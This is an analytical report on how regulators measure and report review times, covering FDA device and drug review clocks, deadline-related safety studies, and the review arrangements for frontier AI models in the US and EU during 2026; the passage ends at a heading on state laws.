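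## How can a regulator report review time so that pauses stay visible?

The FDA's device reviewers, like the EMA but unlike the FDA's drug reviewers, can stop the clock while a company answers questions. Since 2012 the device programme has also had a goal for total review time, including pauses. The programme's record shows that reporting total time as well reveals much about how long reviews take, but can still leave much out.

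### Met goals and longer waits

Most new devices reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The riskiest devices, such as coronary stents, need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence that they are safe and effective. For both routes, the FDA counts "FDA days", which exclude the time a submission spends on hold while the company answers a request for more information.

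From fiscal year 2008, the FDA's goals were to finish 90 percent of 510(k)s within 90 FDA days and 98 percent within 150. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2012) found that the agency met both goals for 2008, 2009 and 2010. The average number of FDA days fell from 75 for submissions received in fiscal year 2003 to 71 for those from 2010. But the average total time rose from 100 days for 2005 submissions to 161 for 2010 submissions, which spent an average of 90 of those days on hold.

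The number of holds had grown. In the first round of review, the FDA cleared 54 percent of the 2003 submissions but only 20 percent of those from 2010, and it asked for more information on 77 percent of the 2010 submissions. FDA officials told GAO that their only alternative to asking was to reject the submission, and in its own analysis, the agency mainly blamed poor submissions. Poor submissions may be the main cause, but they would have had to get much worse in seven years to explain the whole change, so reviewers may also have become stricter.

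According to Citeline's *FDA Employee Assessments Don’t Always Include User Fee Performance Goals*, many device reviewers are assessed partly on whether they meet the time goals, which gives them a reason to use holds. A reviewer who is running out of days can stop the count by sending a letter that asks for more information. GAO's figures can't show how often reviewers did this to gain time, because they don't record why reviewers asked.

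### Counting the company's days too

When Congress renewed the device fees in 2012, the FDA and the industry added a goal for the average total time to decision, which counts every calendar day from receipt of an acceptable submission to the decision. FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, the current agreement, makes the agency and the companies jointly responsible for meeting this goal. The goals measured in FDA days also remain in place.

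Total time also includes extensions. Under the current agreement, if a company sends an unrequested major amendment 60 days into a premarket approval review, the FDA gets another 60 days. The review can still meet its deadline in FDA days, but the extra days appear in the total.

A regulator can meet its goal on one of the two measures and miss it on the other in the same year. The FDA decided 99 percent of the 510(k)s from fiscal year 2024 within 90 FDA days, beating its goal of 95 percent. But the average total time was 139 days, which missed the goal of 124. The FDA attributes the miss to submissions on hold. A year earlier, the average was 127 days against a goal of 128.

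A company normally has 180 days to answer an FDA request that puts its 510(k) on hold, and the FDA deletes the submission if no answer comes. The limit applies to each hold, so a submission with two holds can wait almost a year. Among 2024 submissions in the FDA's surgical devices office, the longest wait for a company was 360 days.

The goal for total time has been less stable than the goal for FDA days. An agreement negotiated in 2016 was supposed to bring the 510(k) average down to 108 days by fiscal year 2022, according to FDAnews' *New Details Emerge on MDUFA IV Reauthorization Commitments*. The current agreement began at 128 days and tightened to 112. The proposed successor, FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, starts at 128 again, 16 days looser than the goal it replaces, and returns to 112 only in its last year. MedTech Dive describes this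 as a decrease from 128 to 112 days, which is true only within the proposal's five years.

### What total time leaves out

The total starts only when the FDA has a submission it can accept. If the FDA rejects a submission as incomplete, the count starts when the company sends the missing material. In the FDA's neurology office, 31 percent of 510(k)s from fiscal year 2023 failed this first check. The share fell to 9 percent the next year, after an electronic template became compulsory. A change like that could bring previously uncounted time spent fixing submissions into the total, making reviews look slower even if nobody waited longer. This office's average total, however, stayed at 156 days.

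When the count ends matters more for premarket approvals, because a letter calling the device "not approvable" counts as a decision even if the company later fixes the problems and wins approval. The FDA sent such letters for 14 of the 69 applications from fiscal year 2023 that it reviewed without an advisory panel.

Suppose the FDA turns away an application, and the company completes it 40 days after first submitting it. The review then takes 180 FDA days plus 105 days on hold, and ends with a "not approvable" letter. The company needs 155 days to respond, and the FDA approves the device 120 days later, 600 days after the first submission. The FDA can report 180 FDA days and a total time of 285 days, which meets both current goals exactly.

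Real figures show a similar gap. The FDA's official average for premarket approvals was 302 days for fiscal years 2021 to 2023. MedTech Dive reports that the investment bank BTIG found an average of about 599 days for original approvals in the first half of 2026. The two averages cover different years as well as using different definitions, because BTIG counted devices approved in that half-year, while the FDA groups applications by the year it received them. GAO, which counted to the final decision, found an average of 627 days for ordinary applications from fiscal year 2008, so the wait for approval may have shortened much less than the official 302 days suggests.

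The official average excludes withdrawn 510(k)s. In fiscal year 2024 the FDA received 3,657 of these submissions but counted only 3,131 in its results on decisions. The other 526, about one in seven, closed without a decision that counts. The industry also wanted withdrawals excluded from the goal for De Novo requests, which cover new types of device with no equivalent on the market. FDAnews reports that the FDA kept withdrawals in that goal because its workload estimates had included them.

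Finally, the average for 510(k)s excludes the fastest 2 percent and the slowest 2 percent. The average for premarket approvals excludes 5 percent at each end and covers three years. Trimming stops a few extreme cases from distorting the figure, but it also removes about 60 of the longest 510(k) reviews each year. GAO's figure of 161 days for 2010 was not trimmed and included withdrawals, so the fall to 139 days by 2024 may be partly due to a change of method.

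### Percentiles and unfinished reviews

The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) provides much better data than the agency's headline averages because it separates the agency's days from the company's and shows how widely they vary. The table covers premarket approval applications from fiscal year 2024 that didn't go to an advisory panel.

| Days to decision | Average | 20th percentile | 40th | 60th | 80th | Longest |
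|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA days | 171 | 175 | 178 | 180 | 180 | 243 |
| Company days | 149 | 13 | 59 | 149 | 340 | 368 |
| Total | 320 | 196 | 236 | 327 | 463 | 591 |

The FDA's own time hardly varies, and most of it ends just inside the 180-day limit. The company's time ranges from almost nothing to a year. A company told to expect the average of 320 days would have a one-in-five chance of waiting 463 days or more. (As with the medians for European reviews, the percentiles in the first two rows don't add up to the total.)

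Average total times for recent years look short because quick reviews finish first. The average for fiscal year 2025 was 240 days, but 13 of the 86 applications still had no decision. For 2026 it was 181 days, based on decisions for only six of 55 applications. Both averages will almost certainly rise as the remaining reviews finish.

The FDA does not calculate its official total until 99 percent of a year's 510(k)s, or 95 percent of its premarket approval applications, have a decision. Waiting makes the total more reliable but delays it. At the end of September 2025, a year after fiscal year 2024 closed, the FDA still had no official total for that year's premarket approval applications. An agency could publish earlier if it listed the unfinished reviews and how long each had already lasted.

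A percentile can also serve as the goal. Japan's drug regulator, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency, aims to finish 80 percent of standard new-drug reviews within 12 months and 80 percent of priority reviews within nine, including the company's time. Companies can plan around such a target more easily than around an average. But it gives the agency no credit for speeding up the slowest fifth. A standard review that has passed 12 months can last another two years without affecting the result, although the delay would raise an average.

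### Recording why the clock stopped

Some regulators say in advance how long their pauses should be. The European Food Safety Authority, which assesses products such as feed additives and genetically modified crops, stops its clock until the company supplies the requested data. It has published indicative deadlines for different kinds of request in each product area, according to Food Safety Magazine's *EFSA Publishes 'Stop-the-Clock' Timelines for Regulated Product Applications*. If the agency also published the actual length of each pause, outsiders could compare it with the deadline and spot unusually long pauses.

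For a standard application to change how a medicine may be sold, such as making it available without a prescription, the UK medicines regulator allows itself 90 days if it sends one letter requesting information and 120 days if it sends two. An on-time percentage for these reviews would need to show how many had the longer limit, because sending a second letter gives the regulator more time.

The number of holds is easy to publish. The FDA already does so for the outside organisations it accredits to review some 510(k)s, along with their average time to a final decision. Reasons are harder. A useful record would distinguish at least these:

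- data that the application should have contained
- new analysis of data already in it
- a question that reviewers could have asked earlier
- an inspection
- a wait for a meeting after the company was ready.

The agency would have to choose the label, and it would rarely choose the third. If companies chose it instead, they would be just as biased in the other direction. An independent auditor could check a sample of pauses against the application and the letters. Quality staff at the FDA's device centre already do something similar. They audited the letters the centre sent in fiscal year 2024 and found that 87 percent of the deficiencies came with a stated basis, against a goal of 80 percent. The same staff could check whether each problem had been visible from the start, although they work for the agency they would be judging.

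### What a full report would contain

No single figure is enough, because each one leaves a way to move days out of sight. The table sets out a minimum.

| What to publish | What it reveals | What it can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Agency days and applicant days for the same products | Long pauses behind on-time reviews | Who caused the pauses |
| Median, 80th and 95th percentiles, and longest time | Long waits for a minority | Reviews that haven't finished |
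| Refusals, withdrawals and deletions, with the days each had used | Failures that drop out of the averages | Applications that the agency discouraged before submission |
| Days from first submission to final decision, across all cycles | Restarts and early repair work | A product that returns as a new application with no link to the old one |
| Number of pauses and the reason for each | Avoidable questions and incomplete applications | Errors or bias in how the agency labels them |

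The FDA's device reports already cover much of the first three rows, but they leave out the days that submissions used before they were withdrawn. The draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 requires the FDA to report average FDA days, company days and total days, but doesn't mention percentiles for these. The agency could therefore stop publishing the percentiles, which are its most informative figures, without breaking the agreement.

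### Should the agency answer for the company's delays?

The main objection to a total-time goal is that it makes an agency responsible for delays it can't control. The FDA can't make a company run a test faster, and it missed its 2024 total-time goal for 510(k)s although nearly every review met its own limit. Missing a goal can also cost the FDA money. The current agreement offered it extra fees if it met four goals for fiscal year 2023, two in FDA days and two in total time. It met three but missed the total-time goal for premarket approvals by 12 days. The FDA attributes the miss partly to the extra time companies had to answer during the COVID-19 pandemic.

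But the FDA's own guidance had given them that time, and the agency had also moved reviewers to emergency pandemic work. Regulators have more influence over applicant time than the objection suggests, because they can ask clearer questions, give advice earlier and refuse needless extensions, as the EMA has begun to do.

A more serious worry is that an agency could meet the goal without getting devices to patients sooner. Reviewers could reject a weak 510(k) on day 85, which ends the count, instead of putting it on hold, which could add six months. They could also encourage a company to withdraw and resubmit, which would take the first attempt out of the average. The FDA publishes rejection and withdrawal rates for each office, so a large shift toward either practice should be visible.

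The shared goal also gives companies little reason to hurry. How quickly one company answers barely changes an average across 3,000 submissions, and if the FDA had met all four goals, the industry would have paid higher fees.

It seems better to judge the agency on the days it spends on a review and to publish total time as a measure of the whole system, with no money tied to it. The draft agreement moves in that direction by keeping both kinds of goal but dropping the extra fees for meeting them.

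## Do deadlines change the decisions regulators make?

Deadlines clearly affect when the FDA approves drugs, because approvals bunch up just before the goal date. Several studies have found that drugs approved just before the deadline have more safety problems later, but this evidence is weaker, and haste may not be the cause.

### The 2008 study and the FDA's reply

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published a study with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the New England Journal of Medicine. They looked at new drugs submitted since the FDA's first review goals began in 1993, and compared those approved in the two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time.

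In Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008), Carpenter reported that drugs approved near their deadlines were two to three times as likely to leave the market over safety concerns. They were two to seven times as likely to receive a new boxed warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label. Manufacturers were also two to seven times as likely to discontinue them because of weak demand.

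The FDA couldn't reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. It then published its own data on 314 new molecular entities it received between 1993 and 2004. The last row of the table combines the FDA's lists of individual drugs, counting each drug once.

| | Approved near the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 88 | 226 |
| Safety withdrawals | 5 (5.7%) | 6 (2.7%) |
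| New boxed warnings | 10 (11.4%) | 19 (8.4%) |
| Either problem | 13 (14.8%) | 23 (10.2%) |

In the FDA's figures, the odds of withdrawal (the number of drugs withdrawn divided by the number still on sale) were 2.2 times as high for near-deadline drugs, and the odds of a new boxed warning were 1.4 times as high. Both differences are in the same direction as Carpenter's, but they could easily be due to chance. If deadlines made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in five for withdrawals and two times in five for boxed warnings.

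Carpenter acknowledged the mistakes the FDA had pointed out, said the agency's records also contained errors, and stood by the conclusion. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected result, a 15 percent chance of a severe safety problem for the 88 near-deadline drugs. The FDA's own lists give the same figure, so by then the two sides seem to have disagreed more about the analysis than about the near-deadline drugs.

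With only 11 withdrawals, a single drug can noticeably change the difference in withdrawal rates. The FDA approved Lotronex, a bowel drug, about six weeks after its six-month deadline, and the drug left the market less than ten months later. If the approval had come six weeks sooner, the withdrawal rates would have been 6.7 and 2.2 percent, a threefold difference instead of a twofold one.

Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the FDA, objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. But the FDA counted only 28 percent of the 314 drugs as near-deadline approvals. Throckmorton may have meant drugs approved in their first review cycle. That would fit the FDA's lists, in which 16 of the 19 comparison drugs with new boxed warnings had needed two or three cycles. The study was therefore probably comparing, in large part, drugs approved on the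 first attempt with drugs the FDA had initially turned down.

### Approvals month by month

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) studied the question again in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, using data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated how likely a drug still under review was to be approved in each month, relative to a baseline. The estimates in the table come from the published version, Carpenter (2012).

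| Month of review | Priority, six-month goal | Standard, 12-month goal | Standard, ten-month goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months before the deadline | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Deadline month | 17.5 | 11.7 | 7.8 |
| Two months after | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Three months after | 9.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| Four months after | 2.1 | 4.9 | 1.8 |

There was no such peak before 1993. When the standard goal moved from 12 months to ten, the peak moved with it, which is strong evidence that the deadline causes it. The second rise, three months after the deadline, probably comes from major amendments, since these can extend the deadline by exactly three months.

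The researchers then followed 337 drugs submitted after 1992. They adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the company's experience and the number of drugs already available for the same disease. Near-deadline drugs had more safety alerts, 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Manufacturers also discontinued more of them, but that difference could have been due to chance.

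These estimates are very imprecise. For withdrawals, the standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.5 to 32 times the odds. The central estimate is three times what the FDA's raw counts give. The longer period and the inclusion of withdrawals in other countries may explain part of the gap, but an estimate based on so few withdrawals also depends heavily on the statistical model. In the paper's favour, no version of the analysis found near-deadline drugs to be significantly safer.

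Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens in the last weeks of a review, when the FDA settles the label and consults outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of a rush to finalise labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee. It is uncertain whether near-deadline drugs were less likely to go before a committee than other drugs of the same period, because the difference was significant in only one of two models.

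### Later studies

Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed about 220 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years, according to the BMJ's summary of their study. About a third had at least one safety event, such as a withdrawal or a new boxed warning. The 52 drugs that the FDA had approved within 60 days of the deadline had safety events at nearly twice the rate of the others. This study is the best support for Carpenter's finding because it comes from a different team and covers 123 events instead of a handful of withdrawals.

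FDA staff reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017). They looked for factors measurable during a review that predicted boxed warnings or safety withdrawals after approval. Drugs with priority review were more likely to have these problems, and according to RAPS, drugs that already had a boxed warning at approval were nearly four times as likely to receive another. Little else was associated with later problems. The researchers concluded that reviewers probably couldn't have detected these problems in the data they had.

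If so, another month of review would have prevented few of them. But the study covered information that is easy to quantify, which leaves out the quality of a hurried discussion about a label. The study was also written by people who work for the agency whose decisions it assessed.

### Deadlines that nobody set

Regulators also seem to hurry when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined thousands of approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15 percent of American approvals and 21 percent of approvals elsewhere, although an even spread would put about 8 percent in each month. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States and before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

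Review goals can't easily explain this pattern, because they run from each application's date and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. The researchers think regulators like to finish pending work before a break. Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The December drugs had been on sale for slightly less time, so longer exposure can't explain the difference. December drugs also had more reports in years when regulators left more of their approvals until that month.

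The European part of the result fits the explanation less well. A drug that goes through the EMA normally gets its authorisation about two months after the scientific opinion, so a December authorisation usually follows an assessment that ended in October. Hurried officials in December could delay or speed up the paperwork, but they wouldn't be judging the trials. (The sample also includes national regulators, to which this doesn't apply.)

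Cohen and colleagues estimate that the December rush causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the EU. For the lower figure, they start with 77 December approvals and about 1,200 reports for each drug. They attribute an extra 20 percent, about 18,500 reports, to haste, and count the 7.6 percent of these that involve a death. But a report records only a suspicion that the drug caused harm, and the calculation assumes that haste explains the whole difference, so the estimate gives only an idea of the possible scale.

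### Haste, or harder drugs?

A drug approved just before the deadline could prove unsafe because reviewers hurried and missed something. But the FDA might approve the easy cases early, so that the drugs left at the deadline are riskier on average. Or reviewers might deliberately use every available day on a drug whose benefits barely outweigh its risks. In that case the riskiest drugs would get the most careful reviews, and a later deadline might not make them any safer.

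Early approval of easy cases can't explain much for standard reviews. Under the ten-month goal, the estimated chance of approval in months eight and nine was zero, so there were hardly any early approvals to compare with. This explanation could matter more for priority drugs, some of which the FDA approves within three or four months.

Comparing drugs approved just before the deadline with those approved just after it would help to separate haste from difficulty. If difficult drugs simply take longer, those approved after the deadline should have at least as many problems. Few standard drugs win approval early, so the comparison group for those approved just before the deadline consists mostly of later approvals. That group had fewer problems, which points towards haste. However, many of the later drugs had been through a second review cycle, in which the company had to correct whatever the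 FDA objected to. The later drugs may also have had fewer users, and rare side effects are easier to detect in millions of patients than in thousands. Vioxx and Celebrex, two painkillers that the FDA approved at the deadline, became enormously popular, and Carpenter and colleagues didn't adjust for sales.

They compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same point in a review before deadlines existed. This is a better test, because a drug that needs ten months of review would have needed ten months in 1985 too. The result supported their conclusion, although changes in drugs and safety monitoring between the two periods could also have affected it.

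Very long reviews, however, have been followed by earlier safety actions. Doernberg and colleagues studied 260 drugs approved since the FDA introduced its breakthrough designation for promising treatments. When a review had taken more than 400 days, the first safety action came in about a sixth of the time it took for drugs with shorter reviews, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. Those reviewers had plenty of time, so the drugs were probably difficult to begin with.

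Cohen and colleagues checked whether the December effect arose because regulators were saving difficult drugs for the end of the year. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others and hadn't spent unusually long under review. The effect also remained after adjusting for market size.

They also worked out when each American drug was due for a decision, to see whether companies were timing their applications to get a lax review. Drugs due in December had no more reports of adverse effects than the rest. This raises a problem that they don't seem to have intended. If the rush made reviews worse, these drugs should have done somewhat worse too, because more of them would have been approved during it. The test may be too weak to detect this, since many drugs are approved in a different month from the one in which they are due. Still, a due date set ten months earlier has little to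 do with how difficult a drug proves to be, so this comparison deserves a larger study.

Haste probably explains some of the problems, especially those that more careful labeling could have prevented, but the evidence doesn't show what share.

### Pauses as a relief valve

A regulator that still has an unanswered question at the deadline can approve the drug despite its doubts, refuse it, or take more time. Pauses and extensions let it take more time without missing the deadline.

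Suppose a new drug has a 90 percent chance of being as good as it looks, in which case it will save 20 lives a month. It has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden defect, in which case it will cause a net 40 deaths a month for the two years it takes to discover the defect and withdraw the drug. A three-month re-analysis would reveal any defect. If the regulator instead refuses the drug, the company takes seven months to resubmit and the second review takes six.

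| Choice at the deadline | Expected deaths from delay | Expected deaths from a defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve now | 0 | 96 | 96 |
| Extend by three months | 54 | 0 | 54 |
| Refuse, then approve after 13 months | 234 | 0 | 234 |

The best choice here is to wait three months. If the rules didn't allow that, approving the drug with doubts unresolved would be better than refusing it. A rigid deadline can therefore lead even a conscientious regulator to approve a drug it would rather have examined for longer.

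The answer changes if the wait is longer or less informative. A six-month pause would result in 108 deaths, more than immediate approval. A three-month re-analysis with only an even chance of finding the defect would result in 102, also slightly more than immediate approval. The finding by Schick and colleagues matters because, if reviewers can't detect the danger in the data, extra review time delays good drugs and catches few bad ones.

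Discovering defects faster also makes it safer to approve a drug despite doubts. If the defective drug in the example left the market after one year instead of two, the expected deaths from approving it immediately would fall to 48, fewer than with the extension. Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999, stayed on the market for more than five years. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to require safety studies after approval. Among drugs that had a safety action within five years, the median time to the first one was 3.1 years for those approved before the law and 1.8 years for those approved after it, according to a study reported in AJMC. The study wasn't designed to show that the law caused the change.

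Regulators don't necessarily make the decision that saves the most lives. A refusal meets the FDA's review deadline as well as an approval does, and Carpenter and colleagues note that it returns the work to the company with much less risk to the agency's reputation than an approval would carry. That might lead an overworked agency to refuse too often. Cohen and colleagues expect a bias towards approval, because politicians and the press count approvals, while companies and patients protest against refusals. Both pressures are real, and which is stronger may depend on the drug, since a refusal is easier when few patients are waiting.

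The safety studies can't show whether deadlines do more harm than good, because they include only approved drugs. They count people harmed by those drugs but leave out people who died waiting for a good one. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may have done more good than harm overall, and Cohen and colleagues point out that a more lenient review could benefit patients if regulators are generally too cautious. Patients' groups had wanted faster approvals, but one AIDS activist whom Carpenter and colleagues quote later regretted the results, complaining that the campaign had let toxic drugs onto the market without rigorous evidence that they worked.

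### Which delays the valve allows

Clock stops and extensions are mostly for missing information, so reviewers who have all the data but need another month to think about it get no extra time. They can either finish late or protect their on-time record by giving the company work that may not be needed.

It would be more honest to let reviewers take one short extension for their own work, provided that they publish the reason. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar end-of-year "holding tank", in which drugs approved during the rush would get one more check in January before going on sale. In the example above, a month's delay would lead to 18 deaths, so the check would be worthwhile only if its chance of catching the defect was at least about one in five. That would be hard to justify for every December approval, but it might make sense for drugs on which reviewers had disagreed.

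Their other suggestion is to cap approvals in any month at twice the average of the previous 11 months. That would spread out the work, but it could delay a good drug because the month's cap had already been reached.

Allowing clock stops and extensions can also weaken the deadline they are meant to protect, because reviewers who can always get more time have less reason to ask their questions early. The FDA allows only one extension per review cycle, which keeps some pressure on reviewers to ask early. Without a firm limit, a pause can do more harm than a refusal. In the example above, where each month of delay leads to 18 deaths, a clock stop as long as the 600-day one for a European cancer drug would lead to about 355 deaths, compared with 234 from refusing the drug and starting again.

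## What review clocks apply to frontier AI models today?

Neither US federal law nor EU law makes developers wait for approval before releasing a frontier AI model. The closest equivalent to a drug review deadline is a voluntary American scheme that gives the government up to 30 days with a new model. In the EU and California, developers must submit or publish documents around the time of release, but officials have no deadline for responding. In the summer of 2026, however, the US government held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with no published limit on how long it could do so.

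### The 30-day window

The voluntary scheme comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a framework with three parts. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. It can give the government access to a covered model before release. It can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early so they can strengthen their defences. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered.

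Under the order, the 30-day window comes before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it the same way. The partners then have the model to themselves for a period that the order doesn't limit. If the government took 30 days and the partners had two weeks, the public would get the model on day 44. News reports, such as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, often describe the window instead as 30 days before public release.

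The number was a compromise. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

The order lacks most of the rules that govern drug review clocks. The clock starts when the developer hands over the model, and the developer chooses both that day and the planned release date. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could give the government only five. The order has no rule for pausing or extending the window, so if reviewers found a flaw on day 25 and the developer needed two weeks to fix it, it would be unclear whether those two weeks counted.

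A developer may release its model when the window closes, even if the reviewers haven't finished, because the order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance. This is the reverse of the default for drugs, which stay off the market until the regulator approves them.

Before the window opens, a developer that asks whether its model is covered may wait indefinitely, because the order sets no deadline for the answer, as the law-firm site WSGR Data Advisor (2026) points out. The FDA, by contrast, has 60 days to check whether a drug application is complete. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't use it to sue over a late answer.

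### What the government hasn't published

The Trump administration finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. The government refused to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

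Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the refusal came with an index of the withheld records, which total 60 pages. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record of the framework's legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies naming the partners cleared for early access. The government's grounds for withholding the records include national security and commercial confidentiality.

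Outsiders know about the seven-page framework only through unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but that neither condition is clearly defined. Models whose weights anyone can download appear to fall outside it. Officials from several agencies run the review and want a version as close to launch as possible. During the review, the developer's staff may have only limited access to the model.

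Asking for a nearly finished model makes sense, since a test of an early version may not apply to the one people will use. But it also means any serious repair will come late. The FDA has public rules for the same situation with drugs, covering major amendments and resubmissions, but it isn't public whether a repaired AI model gets a new 30 days.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that nothing defines when the clock starts, what grounds allow an extension or what happens when time runs out. She wrote as the agencies were finishing their work, and the withheld document may define all three. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models as unknown, along with who has seen the framework and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

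The results of the reviews are as obscure as the rules. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments. There is no public list of the AI models the government has reviewed under the framework or of how long each review took, whereas anyone can look up how many months the FDA took to review Rapiblyk.

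### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after signing the order that disclaimed licensing, the administration took two models off the market with an export control directive. The directive, which Anthropic received on 12 June, barred foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific reasons. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but considered the technique too minor to justify a recall.

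On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations, according to Stratfor. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Access began to return on 1 July.

Press accounts differ on how long the standoff lasted. The Next Web reports roughly three weeks, while Bove (2026) reports two in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 was partially released after 14 days, the controls ended after 18, and Fable 5 started to come back after 19.

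This was a withdrawal after release, which drug regulators treat separately from review. No public deadline required the Commerce Department to decide, and if it had done nothing, the models would have stayed unavailable. Earlier testing did not protect Anthropic either, even though the US government was among those that had tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

### Thirteen days of limited release

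OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June, but instead gave them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government requested the limited release. It adds that the company expected a general release "in the coming weeks" and didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) puts the group at around 20 companies.

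The government cleared a broad launch by 8 July, and the models became generally available on 9 July, according to Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6*. This was 13 days later than OpenAI had intended. The 13 days exclude the time officials spent on the models before 26 June. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities by then, but did not say when it began doing so.

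Neither episode shows how the framework works in practice, because the agencies didn't finish it until a month later.

### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner, who also wrote the Lawfare article on the framework's open questions, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now runs a licensing system, whatever its name, because it determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The piece was published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. Participation is voluntary on paper, but every developer saw Anthropic's best models disappear overnight on 12 June and so has good reason to agree to a request.

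People on both sides of politics hold this view. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more burdensome than President Biden's rules.

The text of the order weighs against Conner's claim of compulsion, because it rules out using the order to create a licence. His evidence is also thin, since it comes from two episodes within four weeks, and in one of them the developer agreed to the restriction. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

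To a drug lawyer, a system is licensing if a product can't be released until the government approves it. GPT-5.6 meets that test, since the public couldn't use it until officials agreed and could use it a day later. Nobody outside the system knows whether later models needed the same permission, so it's harder to call the whole system licensing. If it is, it lacks the features that let drug companies hold a regulator to its timetable, such as a published deadline and written reasons for refusal. Anthropic raised a similar objection. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

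A later agreement added duties for companies but no deadline for reviewing a model. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September six developers signed a four-point commitment to independent audits and internal controls.

### A report to Brussels, with no reply due

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the criteria for "systemic risk", or of learning that the model will meet them. The usual trigger is training that uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This clock can start before release, but it sets a deadline only for the developer.

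The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they put a model on the EU market. The report is the nearest thing in current rules to a safety case because it covers the risks the developer looked for, the tests it ran, its safeguards and its reasons for releasing the model.

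A developer can send the AI Office its full safety report up to 15 business days (about three weeks) late if the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer promptly sends an interim version. The model could already be in use across Europe during that time.

The Code sets no deadline for the AI Office to respond, and developers can release a model without waiting for a response. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models even after release, including by requiring a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can use these powers at any time, so a developer can never consider its model cleared.

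Access to the model itself can also come late. PPC Land reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 June an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, at least a month after the model's April launch.

### State laws

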